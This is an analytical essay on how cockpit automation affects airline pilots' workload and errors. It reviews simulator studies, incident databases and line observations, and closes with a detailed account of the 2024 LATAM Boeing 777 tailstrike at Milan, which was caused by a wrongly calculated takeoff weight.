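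Giving the pilot a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, measures spare attention more directly. Slower responses suggest that flying is taking up more attention. But the extra task adds work, and a busy pilot may ignore it. A task that uses spoken questions can also miss visual workload, since a pilot may answer them easily while looking at the CDU.

Measuring heart rate doesn't interrupt the pilot. Researchers usually express heart rate as a percentage change from a resting value, so a rise from 72 to 81 beats a minute is 12.5 per cent. Roscoe (1992), in *Workload in the Glass Cockpit*, treats heart rate as a sign of arousal, the general level of activity in the nervous system. Roscoe says danger does not normally affect the heart rate of experienced pilots in real flight, which would make it a reasonable guide to how demanding they find the task. Nervousness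 still affects the measurement. Gil and colleagues measured the resting value after the experiment because volunteers are anxious beforehand, but their pilots' heart rates rose more in the first set of trials than in later ones.

Eye movements show how long a pilot spends head-down, looking at the CDU instead of the flight displays or out of the window, but not how hard the pilot is thinking. Flying accuracy is also an incomplete measure of workload, because a skilled pilot can hold an altitude perfectly while working close to the limit.

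### The DC-9 and the MD-88

*The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* (Kanki, Gregorich, Wiener and colleagues, 1991), published by NASA, is the most direct comparison of an older cockpit with a computerised one. Volunteer airline crews flew a mission in a simulator of either the DC-9-30, which has a traditional cockpit, or the MD-88, its glass-cockpit derivative. The study used line-oriented flight training, in which a crew flies a whole trip as it would in airline service and the instructors do not step in.

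The MD-88 captain who climbed through 5,000 feet very probably took part in this experiment. Everett Palmer, who analysed that incident with Leveson, was on the team, and the incident and the experiment involved the same aircraft. If so, 22 crews flew missions of about two hours, and at least one MD-88 crew had to abandon an approach and then climb to a newly assigned altitude.

The differences in performance were generally small, and all of them favoured the DC-9 over the MD-88. The DC-9 crews also rated their own workload lower. The severity of errors did not differ significantly between the two aircraft, and questionnaires about attitudes to automation did not distinguish the groups either.

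The MD-88 crews did not do better on any measure, which is some evidence against the view that automation simply removes work and error. However, there are several other possible explanations for their worse results.

Crew experience may have affected the comparison between the MD-88 and the DC-9-30. Airlines had been flying the MD-88 for less than four years when the study appeared, while the DC-9-30 dated from the 1960s, so some of the MD-88 crews may still have been learning their aircraft. The choice of mission matters too. An abandoned approach makes a crew reprogram the automation at low altitude with little time, which is when Wiener expected automation to be least helpful. A long flight with no changes might have favoured the MD-88.

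The aircraft's design is another possible explanation. The MD-88 is an older airliner with a computerised cockpit added, so results from it may not carry over to an aircraft designed around the FMS from the start.

The finding on errors is weaker evidence than it seems against the prediction that errors in instructing the automation are larger than handling errors. If there were 11 crews in each group, a simple comparison would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average MD-88 crew did worse than about nine in ten DC-9 crews. It could easily have missed a smaller difference.

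### Flying with and without an autopilot

Several crew experiments found the opposite for workload. In *The Effects of Automation and Task Difficulty on Crew Coordination* (Thornton, 1992), 48 pairs of student pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with and without an autopilot. The students had a median of 140 flying hours. They used a modified version of Microsoft Flight Simulator on a personal computer, with one student flying with a joystick and the other working the remaining controls with a mouse.

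Each 45-minute flight delivered relief supplies after a disaster. The crew had to hold 4,000 feet, follow the airways and arrive at checkpoints on time, while working out which route would collect the most useful supplies. The autopilot held the altitude and steered towards a radio beacon. Half the crews flew in wind and turbulence, and half in calm air.

The average TLX score was 58.4 without the autopilot and 52.8 with it, and most of the reduction was in physical work. The pilot's rating of physical demand fell from 69 to 42, while the copilot's hardly changed. Effort fell from 70 to 63 for the two together. The other four scales, including mental demand and time pressure, showed no significant difference. If all six scales had counted equally, physical demand and effort would have accounted for about 3.7 points of the 5.7-point reduction.

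The autopilot improved only one of the three measures of flying. The typical deviation from 4,000 feet fell from 371 to 328 feet, while accuracy in following the course and arriving on time did not change significantly. A 328-foot deviation is large for an autopilot that holds altitude, so the measure probably includes the climb after takeoff.

In turbulence, crews planned worse routes with the autopilot on, scoring an average of 13.8 points against 15.9 when they flew by hand. In calm air, they scored higher with the autopilot on, 15.1 against 14.2. The turbulence result is surprising because an autopilot should free attention for planning. Crews with less to do may also have put less effort into the problem. But the crews flying by hand in turbulence also planned better than other crews did in calm air, which is hard to explain except by chance or a difference between the crews, so I would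 not rely much on the turbulence result.

In Thornton's experiment, turbulence made altitude control worse, but the students who flew in it gave TLX workload ratings no higher than those who flew in calm air. Each crew flew in only one kind of weather and had nothing to compare it with, whereas every crew flew both with and without the autopilot. Ratings therefore seem more useful for comparing two flights by the same person than for comparing different people. This weakens the DC-9 result, because the DC-9 and MD-88 crews were different people, each rating their own aircraft.

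Thornton also describes an experiment by Wickens and colleagues (1989), in which 50 crews flew a twin-seat simulator with or without autopilot controls, in normal conditions and during system failures. Overall, crews with the autopilot performed better and rated their workload lower. When systems failed, however, crews whose two members had similar experience reported a much greater increase in workload if they were using the automation, while mixed crews reported little difference.

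In a 1991 study by Clothier, cited by Thornton, crews of advanced aircraft did better than crews of standard aircraft in line-oriented simulator flights. Clothier thought automation had given the advanced crews extra time to deal with abnormal situations. On normal airline flights, evaluators found that the standard crews coordinated better at first, but the difference had disappeared a year later, after coordination training. The NASA team's MD-88 crews gained no such advantage in the simulator, which suggests that the result can depend on the details of the scenario.

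### Workload on airline flights

Alan Roscoe, a doctor at the British airline Britannia Airways, measured workload on passenger flights. From 1984, he and his colleagues monitored 12 pilots on the older Boeing 737-200 and again after they had converted to the 767, an early glass-cockpit airliner. Two management pilots who switched aircraft every six months gave an especially good comparison. The pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale and wore heart-rate monitors, and an observer in the cockpit also rated their workload.

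Over 73 flights, workload on the 767 was almost always noticeably lower. The researchers took most of their measurements during takeoff, initial climb, approach and landing, so this counts against the strong form of Wiener's prediction, that automation makes the busy phases worse. Automation seems to make those phases easier, at least for experienced pilots in routine flying.

On the 767, automation made departure easier for the pilot flying, even with the autopilot off, because the flight director took its guidance from the FMS. But of 37 pilots interviewed after a year or more on the 767, 32 said that workload had often been higher than on the 737 when they first converted, especially just before and during departure. Workload usually fell below the 737's level after about six months. If many of the MD-88 crews were in their first months on the aircraft, that alone could explain their higher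 ratings.

A low workload score in cruise is not always a good sign, because automation can leave the crew with too little to do. Roscoe's measurements suggested that 767 pilots were sometimes underaroused, mostly in cruise and especially at night. Casner and Schooler (2014, *Thoughts in Flight*) asked whether pilots use the time that automation frees to think ahead. According to Werfelman (2014, *What Were They Thinking*), pilots may not spend all of that time thinking about the flight, and their minds tend to wander when things are going smoothly.

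Workload ratings for the approach and landing averaged below 2.5 when the autopilot landed the aircraft and around 3.5 when the pilot flew by hand. Roscoe took this as evidence that monitoring takes less work than flying. That is true of a normal automatic landing, in which the crew have set everything up and nothing changes.

The researchers then recorded seven 767 pilots handling emergencies in a simulator. Workload rose during failures, but Roscoe judged it extremely unlikely to exceed what two well-trained pilots could handle. There was no equivalent test on the 737, so the data cannot show whether automation made emergencies easier or harder.

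Roscoe was the airline's chief medical officer for most of the study, and he says there were too few data for firm conclusions. The 767 also differs from the 737-200 in ways other than automation, such as being quieter. But the same pilots rated both aircraft, so the study is better evidence on workload than the NASA comparison.

The findings contrast with Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about half of whom said that automation did not reduce their workload, although the 757 and 767 have virtually identical cockpits. Roscoe blames the wording of the survey statement, which included a reason to agree with it, that there is more to monitor. He also wonders whether the two camps differed in personality or ability. A simpler explanation is that each of Roscoe's ratings referred to a particular part of a flight, while the survey statement did not.

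### Replanning a route against the clock

Gil and colleagues studied a change of plan in isolation. Twelve pilots with FMS experience (the researchers excluded a thirteenth) flew simulated 767 arrivals into Reno, Nevada, which lies in a mountain valley. The first arrival clearance, sent to the cockpit as text by data link, always conflicted with a thunderstorm or the fuel limit, so the pilot had to reject it, find another route and get it approved before reaching the first waypoint of the arrival.

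The pilots did this with three levels of help:

| Equipment | Choosing the route | Getting it into the FMS |
|---|---|---|
| Basic CDU | Pick individual waypoints and calculate the fuel by hand | Type it in |
| Enhanced CDU | Pick from several ready-made routes and check the fuel | Load it from the route page |
| Automatic planning tool | Confirm the route the tool proposes | The tool loads it, and the pilot presses one button to activate it |

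Pilots took the longest with the basic CDU and gave it the highest workload ratings. Their heart rates also rose more with it than with the automatic tool, but only while they were deciding on a route. Heart rate did not differ significantly among the three tools while pilots were entering the route into the FMS. The extra strain seems to have come more from choosing waypoints and calculating fuel than from typing.

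But when time was short, pilots failed to finish more often with the automatic tool than with either CDU. The researchers had given them far less time with that tool, on the advice of an expert pilot who overestimated what line pilots could do with a new tool. In the harder trials, the aircraft started 60 nautical miles from the first waypoint with the basic CDU and 10 with the automatic tool. At 450 knots, those distances take eight minutes and 80 seconds to fly.

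Cutting the time available had no clear effect on heart rate or workload ratings, though it lowered the success rate with the automatic tool. Wiener's idea is mostly about time pressure, so this result is a reason for caution about every study in this section that relies on ratings. If ratings do not reflect time pressure, a lower score does not prove that the crew had more time to spare.

Gil and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which workload and performance did not improve together. In a 2009 study by Kaber and colleagues, a controller changed the landing runway during an approach. Pilots who had been using the FMS had lower workload, by both ratings and objective measures, than those who had been using simpler automation. But they were more likely to forget critical procedures and made more errors in controlling the flight path. Chen and Pritchett (2001) found that pilots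 in a simulated emergency tended to follow a computer-generated route even when it was wrong.

In some of these experiments the more automated equipment also had a simpler interface, as Gil and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the reduction in workload may therefore come from the interface rather than the automation.

### Holding a state and changing it

The studies conflict less if we separate two kinds of work. In Thornton's experiment, the autopilot held an altitude and a course that the crew had already chosen. In Roscoe's flights, the crews mostly flew routine departures and arrivals that they had prepared. Automation takes over continuous control in these situations and gives the crew little new work, and workload falls even near the ground.

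A change of plan creates a different kind of work for the crew, who must decide what they now want, translate it into targets and modes, and check that the automation will do what they intended. Gil's basic CDU was the hardest of the three to use for this, and the closest to what most airline crews use. The MD-88 crews probably had more of this work than the DC-9 crews, but the experiment cannot confirm that it caused their higher workload ratings. Kaber's pilots, however, reported lower workload even though their runway changed.

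The evidence supports the weaker version of the workload prediction, in which automation reduces workload in every phase but reduces it least when plans change. It does not establish that automation makes changes of plan harder to handle than they would be in an older cockpit, because Gil's pilots never replanned without an FMS and Roscoe did not report late changes separately. An experiment could test this by giving the same pilots the same late runway change in both kinds of cockpit and measuring their workload minute by minute.

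### Two pilots, one change of work

Workload can also move from one pilot to the other. Roscoe found that a hand-flown departure was easier in the 767 than in the 737 for the pilot flying, but harder for the pilot monitoring, who had to make frequent selections for the flight director. Averaging workload across the crew could hide this shift.

In a further test, five 767 first officers rated their workload over two or three months. On departure they averaged 3.20 when flying and 3.36 when monitoring, and on arrival 3.44 and 3.22. The differences are small, but monitoring a departure was clearly no rest. The ratings from the 767 simulator show a larger contrast between situations:

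| Situation | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Normal instrument departure | 2.5–3 | 2.5 |
| Normal approach and landing | 3–3.5 | 2.5–3 |
| Rejected takeoff | 4–5.5 | 2.5–3 |
| Windshear during takeoff | 3–4.5 | 2.5–3 |
| Engine fire during takeoff | 3.5–5.5 | 4–5.5 |

Rejected takeoffs and windshear are over quickly and depend on handling the aircraft, so the pilot flying carries most of the workload. In an engine fire, the autopilot can do much of the flying while the other pilot works through a long list of actions. Roscoe suggests that a captain might choose to fly in that case, because flying leaves more time for decisions. The figures behind this comparison come from two to nine cases each, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

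The shift is a problem because the pilot monitoring is also the person who should catch the other pilot's mistakes. A late route change means that pilot has to type just when checking matters most. In Wiener's field studies, which Thornton summarises, crews also tended to help each other with programming when workload was high. Both pilots may then be head-down at once, with nobody watching the flight path.

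Loading clearances straight into the FMS removes typing errors and should reduce this head-down time. Gil's automatic tool did cut the time pilots needed to put a new route into effect. But the pilots still had to decide whether the route was good, and in the experiment they knew that the first clearance would need changing. A crew who have received hundreds of correct clearances have much less reason to check the next one for a storm or a fuel shortage.

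## Incident databases and observation of airline flights

Simulator studies show how pilots respond to problems that researchers set up, but not how often those problems arise in service. To learn that, researchers use pilots' own reports, collections of accident investigations, and notes by observers who sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Each source misses some kinds of error, so a mistake can look common in one and rare in another.

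### What pilots report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a database of confidential accounts from pilots and air traffic controllers, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In its newsletter, ASRS said it received several reports a day about the flight management computer, the part of the FMS that does the calculating. Most involved programming errors or crews who did not know how the computer would respond to an entry. In a typical case, a 737-800 crew did not compare their flight plan with the route stored in the computer. Points go missing from the stored route when nobody enters them or the computer drops them.

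Eldredge, Mangold and Dodd (1992), in *A Review and Discussion of Flight Management System Incidents*, classified the errors that crews reported making with the FMS in United States airspace. They studied incidents in which difficulty with the FMS was at least part of the cause. This is a sensible way to catalogue error types, but it leaves out every flight on which the FMS prevented a mistake, so it cannot show whether the FMS causes more errors than it prevents.

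Another analysis of ASRS reports, *Flight Deck Automation: Problems and Concerns as Reported in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1994), found four groups of problems: automation failure, programming errors, distraction while programming, and mismanagement or confusion. These correspond fairly well to four steps of the five-step scheme, respectively execution, entering, monitoring and choosing the mode. The resulting errors included runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. A pilot may therefore enter the data correctly but miss something outside the window while typing.

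Counts of incident reports are a poor guide to how often errors happen. Pilots choose whether to report, and filing can protect them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. Crews therefore have more reason to report an altitude error that a controller noticed than one they corrected unseen. Like survey answers, the reports also rely on memory and leave out mistakes the pilot never discovered.

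### The 2013 joint report

The most detailed comparison of sources is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The FAA and industry set up the working group to update a 1996 FAA report on how crews use automation. Its members, who included Sarter and Woods, came from the regulator, airlines, a pilots' union, universities, and manufacturers including Airbus and Boeing.

The group examined four collections:

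- 26 accidents worldwide since the 1996 report, all with a final investigation report by July 2009.
- 20 major incidents over the same period, meaning events that an official board investigated but that did not count as accidents.
- 734 ASRS reports, filed up to 2007, which the group found by searching for keywords and then reading the results.
- Observations of 9,155 airline flights, which the group received mostly as totals.

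Reviewers read each accident and incident report and recorded which of a long list of problems it mentioned, and one event could count under many headings. They did not reinvestigate the events, so the results depend on what the original investigators or pilots chose to write down. They included only events involving the systems that control the flight path. A figure of 27 per cent therefore means 27 per cent of 26 selected accidents, and a single accident changes the result by almost four percentage points.

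The table shows how often several problems appeared in the three sets of reports.

| Problem | Accidents (26) | Major incidents (20) | ASRS reports (734) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation did something unexpected or unexplained | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| The pilots were out of the loop, and not ready to take control | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| The pilots understood the automation inadequately | 34% | 30% | 5% |
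| The pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Programming was difficult and time-consuming | 12% | 5% | 24% |
| The automation made workload worse | 12% | 15% | 11% |

Pilots and investigators mention unexpected behaviour about equally often, but they explain it differently. Investigators found inadequate understanding in about a third of the accidents, while pilots mentioned it in one report in 20. Pilots cited problems with programming twice as often as investigators did. Some of this difference must be real, since accidents differ from altitude deviations that crews corrected. But pilots are also more likely to describe a hard task than a gap in their own knowledge, and investigators looking back from a crash are more likely to notice what the crew should have known.

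### Manual handling, mode selection and programming

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found a manual handling error in more than 60 per cent of the accidents. This category is very broad. It covers incorrect flap, speedbrake and power settings as well as poor control of the aircraft, and the accident cases included mismanaged autothrottles, failures to watch the speed, and failures to fly the aircraft after the autopilot had disconnected. The figure therefore may not mean that hand flying, which automation was supposed to replace, is still the main source of errors.

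Handling errors also tended to occur in the same accidents as difficulty taking over from the automation and poor understanding of what it was doing. If an autothrottle disconnects, the crew miss it, the speed falls and the pilot pulls back on the column when the stall warning sounds, the reviewers could record three errors for this one accident: a handling error, a monitoring error and a misunderstanding of the automation. In the five-step scheme, the error came well before the pilot touched the column. Counting every contributing error gives a lot of weight to the last person who could have saved the flight, because that person could nearly always have done something better.

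The figures for mode selection are inconsistent. The main text gives mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26. An appendix states that the group identified such errors in only two accidents and in none of the major incidents. The appendix also lists, under inadequate understanding, three accidents in which the crew misunderstood vertical speed mode. Some of the discrepancy may therefore come from how reviewers separated choosing the wrong mode from misunderstanding the right one. A range of two to seven accidents is safer to use than either figure alone.

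Both numbers may also be too low. The working group points out that boards may not have the data to identify a mode selection error. An investigator can often establish which mode was active, but not which mode the pilot had in mind, especially if the crew died.

About 60 per cent of the ASRS reports included some error in using the flight management computer. Crews misread printed clearances, misunderstood controllers, or entered the right information incorrectly, and in almost all cases they did not check that the entry did what the clearance required. In several reports, the crew loaded the runway they expected while still at the gate, were assigned a different one as they taxied out, and did not update the computer. Pilots called this a runway change, although it was the first runway the controller had assigned them. One crew entered a new departure correctly but never pressed the key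 that activates the change, so the aircraft flew the old one.

An aircraft can follow the wrong path even when the pilot has made no mistake. One airline told the group about an FMS that could not correctly handle a simple instruction to reach a certain level by a certain point. Crews could enter the restriction in the usual way and it would look right on a quick check, but the resulting guidance was wrong. In the five-step scheme this is an execution error, but a reviewer with only the pilot's account might well record it as a programming error.

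### Patterns within the reports

The group also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for problems that tend to occur together. Three patterns accounted for most of the variation among the ASRS reports:

1. Crews made errors while programming a clearance that was complicated or did not suit the FMS, often under time pressure.
2. A system failed, and the crew had trouble predicting what this would do to the programmed flight.
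3. Crews lost track of the mode while giving short-term instructions through the mode control panel, usually in a climb or descent and often when busy.

These patterns resemble the steps of entry, execution and mode selection. They emerged from how problems clustered, but the reviewers had already chosen which problems to look for, many of them from earlier work on automation.

Another result shows how quickly outside events can distort a database. Almost 60 per cent of the ASRS reports involved a lateral deviation, meaning that the aircraft was off its assigned track. The monthly count of these reports peaked around the end of 2005. Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth had introduced departures that followed routes stored in the FMS, and crews had so many problems with them that the airports temporarily withdrew the procedures. The autopilots were generally able to follow a track, but the crew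 had programmed the wrong one. A count taken in 2003 would have made lateral errors look much less important, even though the aircraft were the same and the pilots much the same.

The major incidents have a different bias. Boards often chose to investigate them because something unusual had failed, so malfunctions appeared in more than half of the major incidents but in only 15 per cent of the accidents. Someone who looked only at the major incidents would conclude that the machine's execution was the main weak point.

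### Observers in the cockpit

A line operations safety audit (LOSA) avoids some of these problems. Trained observers ride on a sample of an airline's normal flights and record what goes wrong and how the crew deal with it. They see errors that the crew correct or never notice, as well as those that end in a report.

Crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of the observed flights and with bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten finished as the crew had originally planned and entered it in the FMS. A simulator experiment that never changes the flight plan therefore represents about a tenth of airline flying.

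These figures provide the comparison that accident reports lack. If a problem appears in a share *p* of accidents and a share *q* of ordinary flights, the ratio

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

gives a rough idea of how strongly it is associated with accidents. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Crews failed to check each other's inputs or actions in almost 60 per cent of the accidents, more than twice the share on the observed flights, so the ratio is at least three. For malfunctions, with 15 per cent of accidents and 20 per cent of ordinary flights, it is about 0.7.

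Both ratios need caution because investigators and observers count differently. Investigators count a malfunction only when it contributed to the accident, while an observer counts any that occurs, which lowers the second ratio. Investigators also search for missed checks more thoroughly after a crash than an observer can during a flight, which raises the first. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to take a large percentage in an accident sample as proof of a cause, since some problems are common on normal flights too.

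Of the automation errors the observers recorded, crews detected and dealt with 52 per cent before they led to anything further. Another 37 per cent were associated with a second error or an undesired state of the aircraft, such as a wrong altitude or speed. The remaining 11 per cent apparently passed without harm although nobody acted in time. Catching about half is not reassuring for two trained pilots, but we would need the same figures for handling errors to tell whether automation errors last longer.

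### When the errors happen

Of the automation errors that observers recorded, 24 per cent occurred before takeoff, 21 per cent during takeoff and climb, 8 per cent in cruise and 47 per cent during descent, approach and landing. Cruise is usually the longest part of a flight, so the errors are concentrated in the busy phases. This fits Wiener's idea of clumsy automation but does not prove it. Crews give the automation more instructions during a descent, so they have more chances to get one wrong, and errors in hand flying may follow the same pattern.

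The working group also read a sample of more than 2,200 narratives from flights on which the observer had rated the crew's management of the automation as outstanding, or as poor or marginal. In the poorly rated climbs, problems with the flight management computer and problems with modes were about equally common, at 44 and 41 per cent. About half of the mode problems had an adverse consequence, compared with about a quarter of the computer problems.

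Part of the reason is that many of the computer problems were missed checks, which break a rule but do no harm if the other pilot entered the route correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that wrong entries are less dangerous than wrong modes. Crews can still have trouble with modes when they follow the checking procedure, like the nine 747 pilots who looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing.

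Air traffic control was a factor in only 16 per cent of the poor descent ratings, but about nine in ten of those cases had an adverse consequence. Typically, a controller shortened the route or changed the speed, and the crew did not choose a mode that suited the new situation. When a crew had trouble with both the computer and the modes, the consequence was adverse almost 90 per cent of the time. Observers mentioned a lack of knowledge in nearly 40 per cent of the poor descents.

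The better crews relied more on anticipation than on procedure. They briefed each other on likely changes and knew which mode would handle a clearance before it came. In about one in six outstanding ratings for the climb, observers mentioned that the crew engaged the autopilot early to reduce workload or deal with a threat such as weather. This agrees with Thornton's and Roscoe's results, since the autopilot took over a path the crew had already chosen.

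Automation did less well in descents. Crews regularly abandoned VNAV and used vertical speed with the speedbrakes to meet restrictions that the FMS could not easily accommodate. The group describe this as the opposite of reduced workload, because the pilots had to watch the descent and keep recalculating it themselves. But the observations include no comparison group of older aircraft. A crew without an FMS would have had to do the same arithmetic, and possibly more.

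Observers also have biases. Each airline's observers came from the airline itself, and standards probably differ between companies. An observer who has just watched a crew fly through their assigned altitude is unlikely to rate their use of automation highly, so some of the link between poor management and bad outcomes is built into the ratings. Crews may also behave more carefully when observed. Even so, observers sometimes gave an outstanding rating to crews who had done little more than follow the standard procedures. The group worried that airlines may have come to accept less than this as normal.

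### Errors in takeoff data

Large collections of incident reports are particularly useful for studying errors in takeoff data, because surveys about surprises rarely pick up a wrong weight or speed. All three of the working group's sets of reports included takeoff entries that nobody had checked properly.

After two serious incidents in which aircraft struck their tails on the runway at Paris Charles de Gaulle, the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) and the civil aviation authority commissioned a study from LAA, an applied anthropology laboratory in Paris. SKYbrary's *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff* describes how the researchers consulted investigators, airlines and manufacturers. Air France and Corsairfly took part.

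LAA's *Use of erroneous parameters at takeoff* (2008) concluded that errors in takeoff data are frequent but that crews catch most of them. The failures were in calculating the takeoff parameters and entering the speeds, rather than in entering the weight into the FMS. If a crew calculates speeds from a wrong weight and enters them correctly, comparing the screen with the calculation will not reveal the error. To catch it, a pilot would need an independent estimate of the speeds or a rough memory of what they should be.

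Weight errors can easily be large. Crews work with the zero fuel weight, which is the weight of the loaded aircraft without usable fuel, and the takeoff weight, which includes the fuel. In an invented example, an aircraft weighs 200 tonnes without fuel and 300 with it. The minimum speed at which a wing can support an aircraft rises with the square root of the weight, so a crew who use 200 tonnes instead of 300 will calculate speeds about 18 per cent too low. A correct rotation speed of 160 knots becomes about 131. The lower weight also allows a lower thrust setting, so the aircraft accelerates more slowly towards a speed that is too low to fly.

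The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors*, published in 2011, documents 20 international and 11 Australian accidents and incidents between January 1989 and June 2009. According to iTnews' *Safety Bureau calls for new line of defence in flight software*, typical errors included wrong zero fuel weights and takeoff weights, and mistakes in copying or typing a figure. They occurred with manual methods, laptops, handheld computers and the aircraft's own systems. Changing the device seems to change the opportunities for error without removing them.

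The ATSB advise that these errors can happen whatever the pilot's experience, the airline, the aircraft type or the method of calculation. This warning is useful, but it means only that cases have occurred in every group. To compare the safety of the methods, an investigator would need to know how many takeoffs crews made with each, which a list of occurrences does not include.

Errors can be frequent, as the French study concluded, and still lead to only 31 occurrences in more than 20 years if crews catch nearly all of them. If, again with invented numbers, crews made an error in the takeoff data once in every 100 flights and caught 99.9 per cent of the errors before takeoff, one takeoff in 100,000 would use wrong data. If the catch rate fell to 99.8 per cent, the number of takeoffs using wrong data would double, although hardly any pilot would notice a change in the checking.

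The published cases therefore reflect both how often crews make errors and how often the checks fail. They are good evidence of how often the checks fail, but an airline that wants to know how often its crews make errors has to count the mistakes they correct at the gate, which accident boards do not investigate. Observers on the flight deck could count these mistakes if they recorded the original figure as well as the corrected one.

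## Investigations of wrong values entered by the crew

Accident investigators can trace a wrong value from the moment a pilot produced it to its effect on the aircraft, because the recorders preserve both the crew's conversation and the values in the FMS. Investigators can explain why a check failed, but not how often the same check works.

### The subtraction at Milan

On 9 July 2024, a LATAM Boeing 777-300ER with 398 people on board took off from Milan Malpensa for São Paulo and scraped its tail along the runway for 723 metres. The final report from Italy's air accident investigation agency (ANSV), *Accident Boeing B777-300ER, registration marks PT-MUG* (2026), traces the accident to a mental subtraction.

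Three captains were in the cockpit. An instructor in the right-hand seat was the pilot flying. The pilot monitoring, on the left, had 95 hours on the 777 and was due to take his final check on his next trip. The third, a relief captain for the long cruise, did the external inspection and dealt with the cabin crew.

The crew worked out their takeoff figures on two iPads, with a Boeing application that has no connection to the aircraft's computers. It needs the takeoff weight, and its results reach the FMS only when a pilot types them into the CDU. The FMS works out the aircraft's weight separately, by adding the fuel in the tanks to the zero fuel weight that the crew enter. The cockpit recording shows how the tablets and the FMS came to hold different weights (times are in UTC):

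1. At 10:56, about ten minutes before pushback, the relief captain received the final loadsheet and sent it to the instructor.
2. The instructor read out the zero fuel weight, 219.5 tonnes. The trainee entered it correctly, and the FMS showed a total of about 328.9 tonnes, which was right.
3. At 10:58, a controller called to give the flight its place in the pushback queue, and the instructor answered.
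4. The tablets now needed the takeoff weight. The loadsheet gave it as 328.4 tonnes, but the instructor took the total from the CDU and subtracted the fuel for taxiing, about 400 kilograms, in his head. At 10:58:19 he said "228.8", and he repeated it a few seconds later.
5. Both pilots typed 228.8 into their tablets.
6. The trainee read out his results, the instructor confirmed them, and the instructor then dictated them while the trainee typed them into the CDU.

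ANSV later ran the same calculation with the correct weight and the same flap setting:

| | With 228.8 tonnes | With 328.4 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 145 knots | 173 knots |
| VR | 149 knots | 181 knots |
| V2 | 156 knots | 186 knots |
| Assumed temperature | 56°C | 38°C |
| Takeoff thrust (N1) | 92.6% | 101.4% |

The application worked properly. The square-root rule for weight and speed gives 181 × √(228.8 / 328.4), or about 151 knots, close to the 149 knots shown on the tablets. In the five-step scheme, the error occurred in working out a value, and every later step repeated that value accurately.

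### The message nobody understood

The FMS still had the right weight. It normally calculates its own takeoff speeds, which the crew can compare with the ones they enter, and it flags any entry below its calculated minimum. But the crew had just entered an assumed temperature meant for a much lighter aircraft, which reduced thrust so much that the FMS could not calculate valid takeoff speeds for 328 tonnes on that runway. It left its own speeds blank and, at 11:00:31, showed the message "V-SPEEDS UNAVAILABLE", which was a clue to the error.

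Without calculated speeds, the FMS had no minimum to compare the entries with, so it accepted 145, 149 and 156 knots. The crew received no warning that this check was unavailable. The weight error at Milan was so large that the FMS could not calculate the speeds. With a small error, it would probably have calculated them and flagged the low entries.

The instructor read the message aloud and said he did not understand why it had appeared. The relief captain suggested checking the setting that displays the reference speeds, but it was already on. The instructor said to proceed 32 seconds after reading out the message. He told ANSV that he had assumed the two sets of speeds differed by no more than a couple of knots. The trainee remembered vaguely feeling that the speeds were odd, because his preliminary calculation had given much higher ones and a larger flap setting. The new calculation had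 overwritten those figures, so he could not compare the two.

The airline's manual forbade takeoff with this message, but its advice was meant for a light aircraft with too much thrust. It recommended reducing thrust, which was already too low at Milan, and did not tell crews to check whether they had entered wrong data. ANSV lists three earlier 777 events, in 2013, 2015 and 2017, in which crews also missed or misunderstood the message.

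### The takeoff

The takeoff began at 11:25:58. Thirty-five seconds later, the automatic voice announced V1, and at 150 knots the instructor began to raise the nose. The 777-300ER normally leaves the ground with its nose up about 8.5 degrees, and its tail touches the runway at 10. This aircraft reached 8.3 degrees at 160 knots and was still too slow to fly. A protection system reduced the elevator movement to keep the tail clear, but the nose kept rising, and the tail hit the runway six seconds after rotation began.

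The instructor said that something was strange and the aircraft was not going. The relief captain, who had no handling duties, called twice for full thrust. The aircraft left the ground at 178 knots, 800 metres before the end of the runway, and crossed the far end at 155 feet. The crew dumped 72 tonnes of fuel and landed safely, but the aircraft did not return to service for seven months.

More than 28 minutes passed between the spoken figure and the first sign of a problem in the aircraft's behaviour. By then the crew could not safely stop, because they were well past their V1, which was also wrong. This fits the prediction that crews discover instruction errors late. The crew could learn little from the aircraft's behaviour on the takeoff roll, because acceleration varies between reduced-thrust takeoffs and pilots do not expect a fixed rate.

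The accident also shows that work at the gate can pile up shortly before departure. Crews can load the route early, but they have to wait for the loadsheet to get the final takeoff figures. In those last minutes the instructor was teaching, checking the trainee's entries and answering the radio, and he was about to fly from a seat he rarely used. He said before departure that an hour at the aircraft was not enough.

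### Two copies of one error

LATAM's procedure called for both pilots to calculate the takeoff figures and compare the results. This works if their errors are independent. Suppose each pilot enters a wrong weight with probability *p*, and two wrong weights happen to agree with probability *s*. The comparison then misses an error with probability

*p* × *p* × *s*.

If one pilot works out the weight and the other copies it, the comparison misses every error the first pilot makes, so the probability of an undetected error is *p*. With invented values of one in 100 for *p* and one in ten for *s*, an error would go undetected on one flight in 100,000 if the pilots calculated independently, and on one in 100 if one copied the other. If pilots copied a spoken figure on only one flight in 100, those flights would still produce about ten times as many undetected errors as all the others combined.

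At Milan, the matching speeds showed only that two copies of the same program give the same output for the same input. ANSV calls the result a "single point of failure". A third pilot who had typed in the spoken figure would have got the same speeds.

The crew could have found the error only by comparing the weight on the tablets with a figure that did not come from the subtraction. The loadsheet showed 328.4 tonnes and the CDU 328.9. The zero fuel weight of 219.5 tonnes would also have revealed the error, because subtracting it from the tablets' 228.8 tonnes left 9.3 tonnes of fuel for a flight to Brazil, when the tanks held about 109. The trainee had looked at the total on the CDU but no longer remembered it when he heard the instructor's figure. ANSV suspects that the instructor's authority made him less likely to question that figure.

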